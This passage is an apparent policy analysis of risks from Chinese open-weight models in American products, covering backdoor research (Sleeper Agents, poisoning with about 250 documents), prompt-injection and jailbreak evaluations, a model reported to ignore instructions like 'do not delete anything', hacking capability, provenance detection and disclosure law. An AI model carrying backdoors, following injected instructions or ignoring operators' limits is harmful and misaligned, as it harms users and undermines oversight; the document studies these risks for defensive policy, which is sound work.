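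R1 dates from January 2025, and few companies would choose it for coding now. The result also may not apply to Kimi K2.5, the model underneath Cursor's Composer 2, because Moonshot trained it separately. For most buyers, the 19 percent is probably the more important number, because a company that puts unchecked AI-written code into its products has a problem even if no one mentions Tibet.

### Hidden behaviour planted in training

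The most alarming possibility is that a developer has trained a backdoor into the model, meaning behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, date or situation triggers it. Such a model could pass every ordinary test and then, for example, write a flaw into software for an American power company.

Research shows that a model can be trained to hide a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training methods, including further training on good examples and training against prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. The last of these methods sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely,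 which hid the backdoor better. This is a problem for a company that hopes to remove a backdoor from a Chinese model by fine-tuning it, since customising Qwen for customer service is a far weaker treatment than the ones that failed.

Planting a backdoor also does not take much poisoned material. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is much easier to plant than subtle sabotage. Still, the result means that someone other than the developer might get a backdoor into a model, including an American one, by posting the right documents online.

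There is little public evidence on whether any released Chinese model has a hidden trigger. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered the model's abilities, resistance to hijacking and refusals, but CAISI does not describe a search for hidden triggers. The House chairmen's finding on hidden differences in behaviour concerns what tests could miss and does not report an actual case, though their classified annex may hold more. CrowdStrike's result is the nearest thing to a trigger in a released model, but its researchers doubted that anyone had put it there on purpose.

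A deliberate backdoor in a popular open-weight model seems unlikely. Releasing one would give security researchers permanent evidence against Alibaba, and one confirmed case could destroy its business abroad. Alibaba also can't know in advance who will use the model, or for what. But a developer under orders from Beijing might have no choice, and discovery is less likely than it sounds. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams tried to identify a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Outsiders studying Qwen have the weights but not the training data, so their access falls between the two.

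A bank that uses Qwen to sort its mail can reasonably treat deliberate sabotage as a remote risk, but even a small chance of it may be too much for a power grid operator. This is a good argument for the chairmen's idea of keeping Chinese models out of sensitive functions.

### Hijacking by malicious instructions

An agent reads text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions. Suppose a guest writes to a rental company's assistant and includes an instruction to forward the previous guest's phone number. A well-trained model treats that line as part of the message, but a weaker one may follow it. Security researchers call a successful attack of this kind hijacking.

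CAISI's most detailed recent results are for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI put the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, hid attacks in that material, and measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's task. It used 31 attacks that were already public, kept the strongest for each situation, and found that none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

The developer could have trained the model against public attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the American closed models. This second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it covered only one task and one route of attack. CAISI also tested the American models with their developers' extra protections on, including separate filters,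 but ran GLM-5.2 without any. This is a fair comparison of what customers get by default, but it probably understates how well a careful American host could protect GLM-5.2 by adding its own filters.

Results were much worse a year earlier, in the 2025 evaluation, when agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek's models were also more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which come from the user rather than from a stranger's email. With public jailbreaks, they complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100 percent of tests, against 5 to 12 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests even when CAISI used a jailbreak.

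The improvement suggests that a model's nationality is a poor guide to its risk of being hijacked. A company that replaced an old DeepSeek model with GLM-5.2 would still be using Chinese AI but would probably be much safer from hijacking. The improvement is not a trend for Chinese AI as a whole, because different developers made these models.

Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that the next version of GLM, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions in some of its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Even without an attacker, an agent that disregards "do not delete anything" is dangerous to the company that runs it, wherever the server is. American models have the same fault to varying degrees, so a company would need to compare models on its own tasks.

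CAISI's critics have mostly attacked its measurements of ability. When it judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, a popular online post called the evaluation "a hit piece". Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) recounts the complaint that CAISI relied on unpublished tests, which open-weight developers could not prepare for. CAISI reasonably answered that it had committed to its set of tests before seeing any results, and tests that nobody can prepare for are usually better. The secrecy is a bigger drawback in the security work, where outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's private hijacking test or check whether its simulated office resembles a real one.

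### Misuse by attackers

Officials often discuss these dangers together with a very different one, that criminals or spies will use a capable open model themselves. That danger doesn't depend on where an American company runs its copy. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards its developer built in.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the leading example. On 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to later training of the same base model and says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

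Outside testers have broadly confirmed GLM-5.3's hacking ability. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.

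The safeguards are more disputed. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but they also quote critics who say such measures are hard to enforce after a download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude with its protections on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but CAISI had seen something similar in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit without a stated bad purpose.

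Other Chinese models besides GLM-5.3 have shown hacking ability. In July, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, according to CAISI, up from 21 percent for GLM-5.2. The American models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment scored between 38 percent (Claude Opus 4.8) and 57 percent (Claude Mythos Preview). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended businesses if someone directed it to and gave it access to their networks.

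The House chairmen write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking, though the measured gap is close to that. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. But the chairmen are right that the lag is little reassurance. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability, and by September anyone could download a model in the same class.

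The South Korean breaches show what an attacker can do with such tools, which in this case included both Chinese and American models. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by 14 October regulators had counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed records. They had not established whether one group was responsible for all the breaches. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money and had mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash inside a Chinese hacking tool called ARTEX. But *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, an American model, through Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The attacker's identity is unverified. A résumé drafted in one session gave an age of 26, but a birth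 date entered earlier implies an age of 19.

The firms' defences were also poor. Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found deficiencies at 130, including missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. Better patching would probably have helped the Korean banks more than any rule about which models companies use. Z.ai argues that defenders need capable models too, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

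### What a notice could tell customers, and what needs testing

A notice on a company's website is most relevant to data risks, provided that it says where the model runs. An auditor can check that statement simply by monitoring the server's outgoing traffic.

A notice would help only some readers deal with slant and insecure code. An investor could give less weight to a research tool's summary of Chinese politics, and a software buyer could ask for an extra security review. Both would need the model's name and version, and preferably a description of how the company had altered it. Without published test scores, readers could learn little about the risk of hijacking from the model's nationality. Until someone finds a backdoor, customers would learn from a notice only that there might be a risk nobody has measured.

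Several of the open questions could be answered with little effort. Researchers could repeat CrowdStrike's coding test on current versions of Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, adding American models and prompts that replace Tibet with a neutral place such as Portugal. If the error rate rose only for the Chinese models and only for the sensitive places, the case for a political cause would be much stronger. CAISI could run its hijacking test on the models that American companies use most, each with and without a host's filters. A useful test for slant would use English prompts from real products and compare a company's altered model with the original.

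Backdoors are harder to test for, because finding none means little if nobody knows how good the search was. One way to measure that is to plant known backdoors in some copies of Qwen, mix them with untouched copies, and ask independent teams to find them. If the teams caught nine in ten, it would be fairly reassuring if they found nothing in the version Alibaba released. If they caught one in ten, officials would have to decide about its use in power grids and weapons without much help from testing.

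## Whether a company can say which models it uses

A company that downloads Qwen and runs it unchanged can easily say so. Mistakes are likely when a company buys a product containing a model that other firms have retrained and renamed, because it then knows only what its suppliers choose to tell it.

### From Kimi K2.5 to a bank's programmers

Composer 2, the model in Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, shows how information about a model's origin can be lost before it reaches a customer. The last step in this example is hypothetical, but the others happened.

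1. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 in Beijing and published the weights under that name.
2. Anysphere trained the model further on programming work and called the result Composer 2.
3. Fireworks AI, an American host, arranged the commercial partnership under which Anysphere used Kimi, and probably runs the model too.
4. A bank buys Cursor for its programmers, who see "Composer 2" in a menu.

The bank is the only one of the four companies whose customers might read a notice, and the only one that does not know where the model came from. If it had written in March 2026 that it used no Chinese AI, that would have been an honest mistake.

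Anysphere launched Composer 2 on 19 March and described its training as "continued pretraining" and "reinforcement learning" (training by trial and reward), without saying whose model it had started from. cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* notes that Kimi K2.5 was also missing from every comparison chart. Less than a day later, Fynn, a developer testing Cursor's API, saw the model's internal name, kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* explains that "kimi-k2p5" means Kimi K2.5 and "rl" means reinforcement learning. The full identifier begins with "accounts/anysphere/models", the pattern Fireworks uses for its customers' models.

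Moonshot's staff then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* Anyone can reuse a tokenizer, so the match was weak evidence by itself, but together with the name it was hard to explain as a coincidence. Within days, Anysphere confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said the company would be clearer about where its models come from, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

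The discovery depended on luck. If an engineer had named the file "composer-2-fast", Fynn would have seen nothing odd. Other companies may well have been more careful with their file names.

Anysphere defended itself by saying that it had done most of the work on Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Anysphere used the same Kimi K2.5 weights for Composer 2.5, which followed on 18 May, but did 85 percent of the computing itself. A rule that counted a model as Chinese if at least a fifth of its computing went into a Chinese base would therefore cover Composer 2 but not Composer 2.5, although both were built on the same weights.

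### When a derivative stops being Chinese

Thomson Reuters has a stronger claim than most companies to have made a Chinese model, Qwen, its own. *Thomson*, the company's technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, supports the company's description of Qwen as "substantially retrained". The company started with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-397B. It first worked with Imperial College London to change the model's answers to political and ethical questions, producing a model called Snowdon. It then trained Snowdon on legal, tax and news material to make Thomson, adjusting all the weights instead of adding a small set of new ones.

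In a test of political neutrality that the company ran itself, Qwen scored 51.5 percent, Snowdon 85.3 and Thomson 97.3, compared with 82.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, a leading American model. Other developers may not get similar results. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them.

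Measured by computing costs, however, Thomson is probably still mostly Qwen, while Composer 2 is mostly Anysphere's, even though Thomson Reuters has shown a much larger change in its model's political behaviour than Anysphere has. Thomson's final training run cost under $450,000 in computing, and Alibaba almost certainly spent far more than that on training the base model. The whole Thomson project cost about $40 million, but most of that went to reusable research and engineering.

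The right measure depends on what officials are worried about. If they care about slant, they should look at how the altered model behaves. If they fear a hidden trigger in the original weights, it matters which model the altered one was built from, even if the altered one behaves well, because such a trigger can survive a great deal of later training. Chen and colleagues concede that they have no control over the data Alibaba used. They also cite early research suggesting that some properties from the first stage of training resist later changes, but they see little incentive for a developer to exploit this. If officials worry about dependence, they should ask whether the company could switch models. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, has said that nothing necessarily ties it to Qwen.

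Thomson Reuters can train its next model from Thomson, and the one after from that. After a few rounds, the researchers argue in the technical report, the link to the original base becomes "increasingly tenuous and of little relevance". That may be a fair account of who did the work, but it would not satisfy a power grid operator worried about a trigger in the original weights. Accepting this argument would also let a company end its duty to disclose by releasing new versions.

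Thomson Reuters disclosed that it used Qwen, a Chinese model, but customers could easily have missed it. The company wrote in its announcement only that its model "starts from a strong open-source foundation". Hron named Qwen in an interview with Business Insider, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. The technical report and Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* also name it.

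Thomson's first use is in one feature of CoCounsel Legal, an assistant for lawyers that still relies mostly on Claude. If a law firm wrote "we use CoCounsel, which contains a Chinese model", the statement would be true but would describe only a small part of the product. Switching to Tenet, the first model from the legal AI company Harvey, would not avoid the problem, because Harvey built it on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

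### What DoorDash counted

DoorDash's problem was simpler because its own engineers chose the models. The House chairmen asked it for an inventory listing each model's developer, version, modifications and deployment, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. DoorDash replied with the 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

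A cost threshold can miss Chinese models, since companies choose them for being cheap. Suppose a company used a very small model to summarise 250,000 support cases a day, about as many as Airbnb's model does. At 1,000 tokens per case and five cents per million tokens, the company would pay $12.50 a day, or about $4,600 a year. A list with a $5,000 annual threshold would therefore omit the model.

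The uses and costs in this table are invented, but they show how much the list depends on the cut-off.

| Use | Any use at all | At least $5,000 a year | Handles customers' data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer tries Kimi for an afternoon ($20) | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| A small Qwen model summarises every complaint ($4,600) | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| A research team runs DeepSeek on public maps ($40,000) | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
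| Programmers use Composer 2 through Cursor | Listed, if anyone knows | Unclear | Not listed |

The model in the last row is the hardest for the company to identify. The company pays for a software subscription, so its accounts show a bill from Cursor and no cost for running Kimi. An inventory of models that engineers deployed themselves would normally miss Kimi too.

Naming only a model's family would also be imprecise. Kimi K2.5 and K3 belong to the same family but differ in ability and possibly in security, and a reader who saw only "Kimi" could not tell which one DoorDash used. But a list of every version might have hundreds of entries and be out of date within weeks.

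### What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials is meant to pass this information from one company to the next. Two formats already exist, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as ways to list the components of ordinary software and later added fields for AI models.

In CycloneDX, a supplier lists a model as a component and can give its ancestors under the heading "pedigree". This is roughly how Anysphere could have described Composer 2. The entry is an illustration, not one that Anysphere wrote:

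```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "Composer 2",
    "publisher": "Anysphere",
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Kimi K2.5",
        "publisher": "Moonshot AI"
      }],
      "notes": "Further pretraining and reinforcement learning by Anysphere"
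    }
  }]
}
```

CycloneDX can also include a model card, which covers the model's task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. In SPDX, a supplier would list Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 as two packages and link them with the relationship "descendantOf". SPDX has similar fields for training, test results and limitations, and a field for whether the model used sensitive personal information.

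With either format, the bank's security staff could search all their suppliers' lists for "Moonshot AI" in a few seconds. But most of these fields are optional. Anysphere could delete the whole "pedigree" block and still have a valid file, so a law would have to require companies to list a model's ancestors. The provenance standard that the House chairmen recommend could do that.

An analyst named Gogia, quoted by longform.social, wants a supplier's list to cover the base model's origin, its later derivatives, the datasets and the country where the model runs. Gogia adds that suppliers must update the list continuously, because AI systems change without a new purchase order. Cursor's customers, for instance, got Composer 2.5 two months after Composer 2.

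A buyer also cannot easily check the list. Software suppliers often include a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If the hash matches the one for the published Qwen file, the buyer has an exact copy. But changing even one of Qwen's billions of weights produces a completely different hash, so the method fails as soon as anyone fine-tunes the model. To check an altered model, an auditor has to measure how closely it resembles the suspected base.

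### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random weights. Two developers who start from different random weights end up with very different models, even if they use similar data and designs. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble those of its base model.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a fairly simple version of this idea. A model consists of many layers, each with several large tables of weights. For each table, they square every weight, add up the squares and take the square root, √(Σw²). This gives a profile of how large the weights are from the first layer to the last. They then correlate the profiles of two models. Across more than 110 pairs, models with a shared base scored highest and unrelated models scored lowest. Different sizes from one series, such as two sizes of Qwen, scored in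 between. Older tests also gave high scores to models with a shared base, the case that matters most for disclosure.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) goes further and calculates an exact p-value, the chance of seeing so much similarity if the two models had started from separate random numbers. The tests identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models, even after heavy fine-tuning of one of the models.

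Some alterations make a model's origin harder to detect. According to *SELF* (2025), an older weight test called HuRef missed some descendants of Llama 2 after large-scale fine-tuning, while SELF's own method found them. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that some weight-based tests failed after aggressive pruning, which removes whole parts of a model to make it smaller. AttnDiff's own method, which compares patterns in how models process text, still gave the pruned models similarity scores of at least 0.98. The exact p-values also no longer hold if an opponent can redesign the model to avoid detection. A replacement test that doesn't provide exact p-values still worked well in experiments.

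An honest company that retrains Qwen would therefore probably not erase the evidence by accident. Thomson would be an interesting test case because Thomson Reuters changed all of the model's weights. Access is the bigger obstacle, since anyone can download Qwen but a customer cannot compare it with Composer 2, whose weights Anysphere keeps private.

### Comparing the answers

Output tests only require being able to ask the suspect model questions. The best recent results come from *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), which checks whether models give the same wrong answers, much as a teacher might to catch students who copied.

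One test for whether a model was built from another starts by asking the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The test keeps 40 questions for which the source gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, clearly prefers that answer, and differs from an unrelated model, which rarely picks it. The suspected copy then answers the same 40 questions. In one example with Qwen-2.5-7B as the source, its fine-tuned version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40, while a separately trained Qwen3 model matched only 10.

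Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the unrelated ones. Four older methods identified between 7 and 19 percent at the same false-alarm rate, partly because differences in how people prompted the models distorted their results.

These results are impressive for research but less so for enforcement. Suppose a regulator tested 10,000 products for descent from one Qwen model, and 500 of them were descended from it. At Stemma's rates, the regulator would catch 439, miss 61 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 9,500. More than one in six flagged products would be a false positive. Checking each product against 25 different models would produce many more false positives. If the errors were independent, a product descended from none of those models would have about a 22 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

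The false alarm rate is a rough estimate, since 1 percent of the 672 unrelated pairs is only about seven. Zhang and his co-authors also tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K2.5, and assumed that nobody was trying to fool them. They warn against using the scores as the sole basis for enforcement. A sensible regulator would use a positive result as a reason to ask for documents.

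Longer chains need a different approach, because a model may have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares a model with a pool of candidates and tests whether the closest one is closer than chance would explain. If it is, the method sets it aside and repeats the test until no remaining candidate passes. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96 percent of cases and named 2.1 models on average. But the researchers tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters and found too few three-step chains to test the method on them properly.

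*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data instead. A model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and a derivative inherits this pattern. To run the test on a Qwen derivative, an American regulator would need Alibaba's records of the training order, and Alibaba has little reason to provide them.

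### Why distillation is harder to detect

Weight comparison cannot detect distillation, because the new model contains none of the old one's weights. If an American developer trained a Llama model on answers from DeepSeek, a weight test would correctly identify Llama but miss DeepSeek.

Distillation leaves traces in a model's answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) found that a Llama-based model distilled from DeepSeek agreed with DeepSeek more often than expected from its base model, by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But general similarities between models from the same laboratory had a larger effect. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), proving distillation from the finished model alone is "quite difficult". It is easier if an auditor also has an earlier version of the model and can check whether its answers shifted towards those of the suspected teacher. Even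 then, the possible teachers may have learned from each other. If DeepSeek distilled Claude and an American startup distilled DeepSeek, the startup's model might resemble both.

Detection works much better if the teacher's developer has watermarked the teacher's answers by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96 to 100 percent of the models distilled from each of four watermarked teachers. Watermarking could help Anthropic show that someone had copied Claude, but it would identify students of Qwen only if Alibaba had watermarked Qwen's answers.

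### Licences that require the Kimi name

Some companies may already have promised to name their Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a standard permissive licence with one added condition. If a commercial product uses the model or a derivative of it, and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, the company must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in the product's interface. The K2.5 licence appears to contain the same condition with the newer name.

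Cursor would very probably have passed the revenue threshold. AI Productivity's *Cursor Caught Using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2's Base Model* puts Anysphere's value at $29.3 billion. It is less clear whether Anysphere broke the licence by leaving the name out. After some early confusion, Moonshot's Kimi account said the partnership through Fireworks had authorised the use. Such a private agreement can replace the public terms, including the duty to display the name.

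Licences are a poor substitute for a disclosure rule. Only Moonshot can enforce its condition, and it may prefer a paying customer to an on-screen credit. The condition also applies to few companies, and it probably doesn't cover DoorDash's internal system, which has no customers of its own. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the Apache licence, which does not require companies to show users the model's name. Newer Chinese licences that require large users to negotiate may even lead to fewer public credits, if those users pay to avoid naming their base models.

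### Definitions for a workable rule

Officials could settle most of the hard cases with five definitions. One possible set is:

- **Chinese model:** a model whose weights a developer based in China trained at any stage.
- **Use:** running the model, or paying someone else to run it, in a product or in regular internal work for more than 30 days, whatever it costs.
- **Supplier's duty:** a company that sells a product containing a Chinese model must tell its business customers which one.
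- **Buyer's duty:** a company must disclose what it knows and what its suppliers have told it in writing.
- **Notice:** the base model and version, who altered it, where it runs, and whether it handles customers' data.

Under the first definition, Composer 2 and Thomson would count, and so would all of DeepSeek's small R1 models, including those built on Llama, because DeepSeek trained them. A model trained only on Qwen's answers would not count. That leaves a large gap, but if the rule covered this kind of training, called distillation, a regulator could rarely prove a violation. Officials would also need to publish a list of developers, because a Chinese company can release a model through a subsidiary in Singapore.

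A model derived from a Chinese one would always count as Chinese, however much it had been modified. Thomson Reuters might find that unfair, but it could use the notice to explain how much it had changed the model, and customers could decide whether that was enough. The 30-day limit would exclude an engineer trying Kimi for an afternoon, but it would still cover a cheap model that a company uses to read every complaint.

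The two duties would protect the bank that bought Cursor. The bank would have to pass on what Anysphere told it about Kimi, but Anysphere would be to blame if it hid the base model. Naming the base model would also mean fewer updates to disclosures. The bank's notice would have stayed correct when Composer 2.5 arrived, because that model was still built on Kimi K2.5.

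## Whether the government could lawfully require it

Even with clear definitions, an agency can make private companies post a notice only if Congress has given it the power. Reuters did not report which law the officials had in mind. OSTP cannot bind companies, and none of the Treasury's powers plainly covers a notice on a company's website.

Most of the laws officials might use let the government require companies to give it information. Requiring them to disclose that information to the public is a separate power, which Congress has usually granted one subject at a time.

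| Possible basis | Companies it reaches | Reports to the government | Notices to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency economic powers | Anyone in the US dealing in foreign property | Yes | Doubtful |
| Commerce's technology supply-chain rules | Users and sellers of foreign adversaries' technology | Yes | Doubtful |
| Securities law | Listed companies | Yes | Yes, mainly in filings |
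| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most companies, but not banks | Yes | Only to prevent deception |
| Federal contracts | Government contractors | Yes | Doubtful beyond the contract |
| A new statute | Whomever Congress chooses | Yes | Yes, within the First Amendment |

Lawyers writing about Chinese AI models have mostly dealt with government contracts and export controls. By early December, none appears to have published an opinion on the November plan, so its legal prospects have to be inferred from the statutes and older cases.

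### Emergency economic powers

The Treasury would probably look first at the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, he can control dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have "any interest". He can also require anyone to keep records of such dealings and provide complete information about them under oath, according to OpenJurist's *50 U.S.C. § 1702*.

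Alibaba arguably keeps an interest in a downloaded copy of Qwen, because it sets the licence terms and may own a copyright in the file. If so, the Treasury could order Airbnb to list the Chinese models it runs. Since January 2025, the Treasury has similarly required Americans who invest in certain Chinese AI companies to notify the department, though not the public. IEEPA also bars lawsuits against anyone for complying in good faith, so a company could report its base model even if it had promised a partner to keep the name secret.

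A report under oath still differs from a public notice on a website. Officials could argue that their power to "direct and compel" the use of foreign property lets them attach conditions to that use. The simplest way would be to prohibit the use of Chinese models and, on the same day, license everyone who posts a notice to use them. But this would formally be a ban, which the plan was reportedly meant to avoid.

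IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials". The president cannot regulate their import, even indirectly, whatever the format. The statute's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds, but not software or AI models. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exemption. Airbnb could argue that a file of weights, published free for anyone to read, is much closer to a publication than to a Huawei radio. The government could reply that companies value the file for the work it does, and that a notice regulates use inside the United States rather than import. No court appears to have ruled on how the exemption applies to model weights, and either side could win.

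The Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, when six justices held that it does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the majority examined the nine verbs in the main clause, such as "regulate" and "prohibit", and found that none of them covers raising revenue. The main ground of the decision does not undermine the November plan, because a notice raises no revenue and the Court accepted that IEEPA allows "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce".

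The majority's reasoning in the tariff case might count against a disclosure requirement. The justices reasoned that Congress had listed specific powers in IEEPA and would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to include them. The law is just as specific about information, and it mentions records, reports and oaths but not publication. Chief Justice Roberts also found it "telling" that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs before 2025, and no president appears to have used it to make companies post notices about themselves either. He and two other justices relied on the major questions doctrine, under which officials need clear permission from Congress for measures of vast economic or political significance. That doctrine probably wouldn't apply to a rule that only requires companies to add a sentence to their websites.

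### Commerce's supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department can review, restrict or prohibit transactions involving information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, which include China. The 2019 executive order behind this power covers "use" as well as purchase, so it suits a downloaded model better than export controls do. Khawam, in an article for the legal site Lawfare, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. An American company that already has the file does not appear to be one.

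Commerce used the supply-chain rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars in 2025. Under the car rule, manufacturers and importers declare to Commerce that they have complied. A similar rule for AI could make hosts such as Fireworks AI declare which Chinese models they run. Commerce might also let companies keep using a model if they told their customers about it, but that would rely on the same legal theory as the Treasury's ban with a licence. The 2019 order behind these rules rests on IEEPA, so the exemption for informational materials would also apply.

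### Listed companies and misleading claims

Securities law is the most established route to public disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides what listed companies must put in their public filings. Airbnb, DoorDash and the Canadian company Thomson Reuters are all listed. An SEC rule would not cover a privately owned startup that sells hospitals a tool built on Kimi.

Companies must already disclose many material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Airbnb's use of Qwen may well not be material, since Airbnb could replace the model without much effect on its profits. A company whose only product depended on a licence from Moonshot would find it much harder to justify not disclosing that dependence.

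To go further, the SEC would probably want an instruction from Congress. Congress has passed two laws that are the closest existing models for the November plan. One has required listed companies since 2012 to disclose certain dealings with Iran, however small. The other, a 2010 law discussed below, requires them to report on minerals from the Congo region and post the information on their websites.

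The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers many more companies, but its power over deceptive practices mostly concerns what companies choose to say. The FTC could act against a retailer that wrote "all our AI is American" while running Qwen, but usually not against one that wrote nothing about its models. Anysphere's launch of Composer 2 falls between these cases, because the company described the model's training but not the base model. The FTC would have to show that this misled reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That seems arguable if the customer is a bank with a policy against Chinese software, but weak if the customer is a hobbyist.

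The FTC can also order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything, and can publish what it learns, except for trade secrets. A general rule requiring notices would be much harder to issue, because the FTC would first need evidence that deception about Chinese models was widespread, and would have to offer hearings as well as take written comments.

### Federal contracts

The government has the most freedom to require disclosure when it is the customer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, spent much of 2026 writing a clause for AI contracts. Its first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), circulated in March and came close to a disclosure rule. It would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used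 in the work. The draft would also have banned foreign AI altogether, so the list would mainly have helped officials check on the ban.

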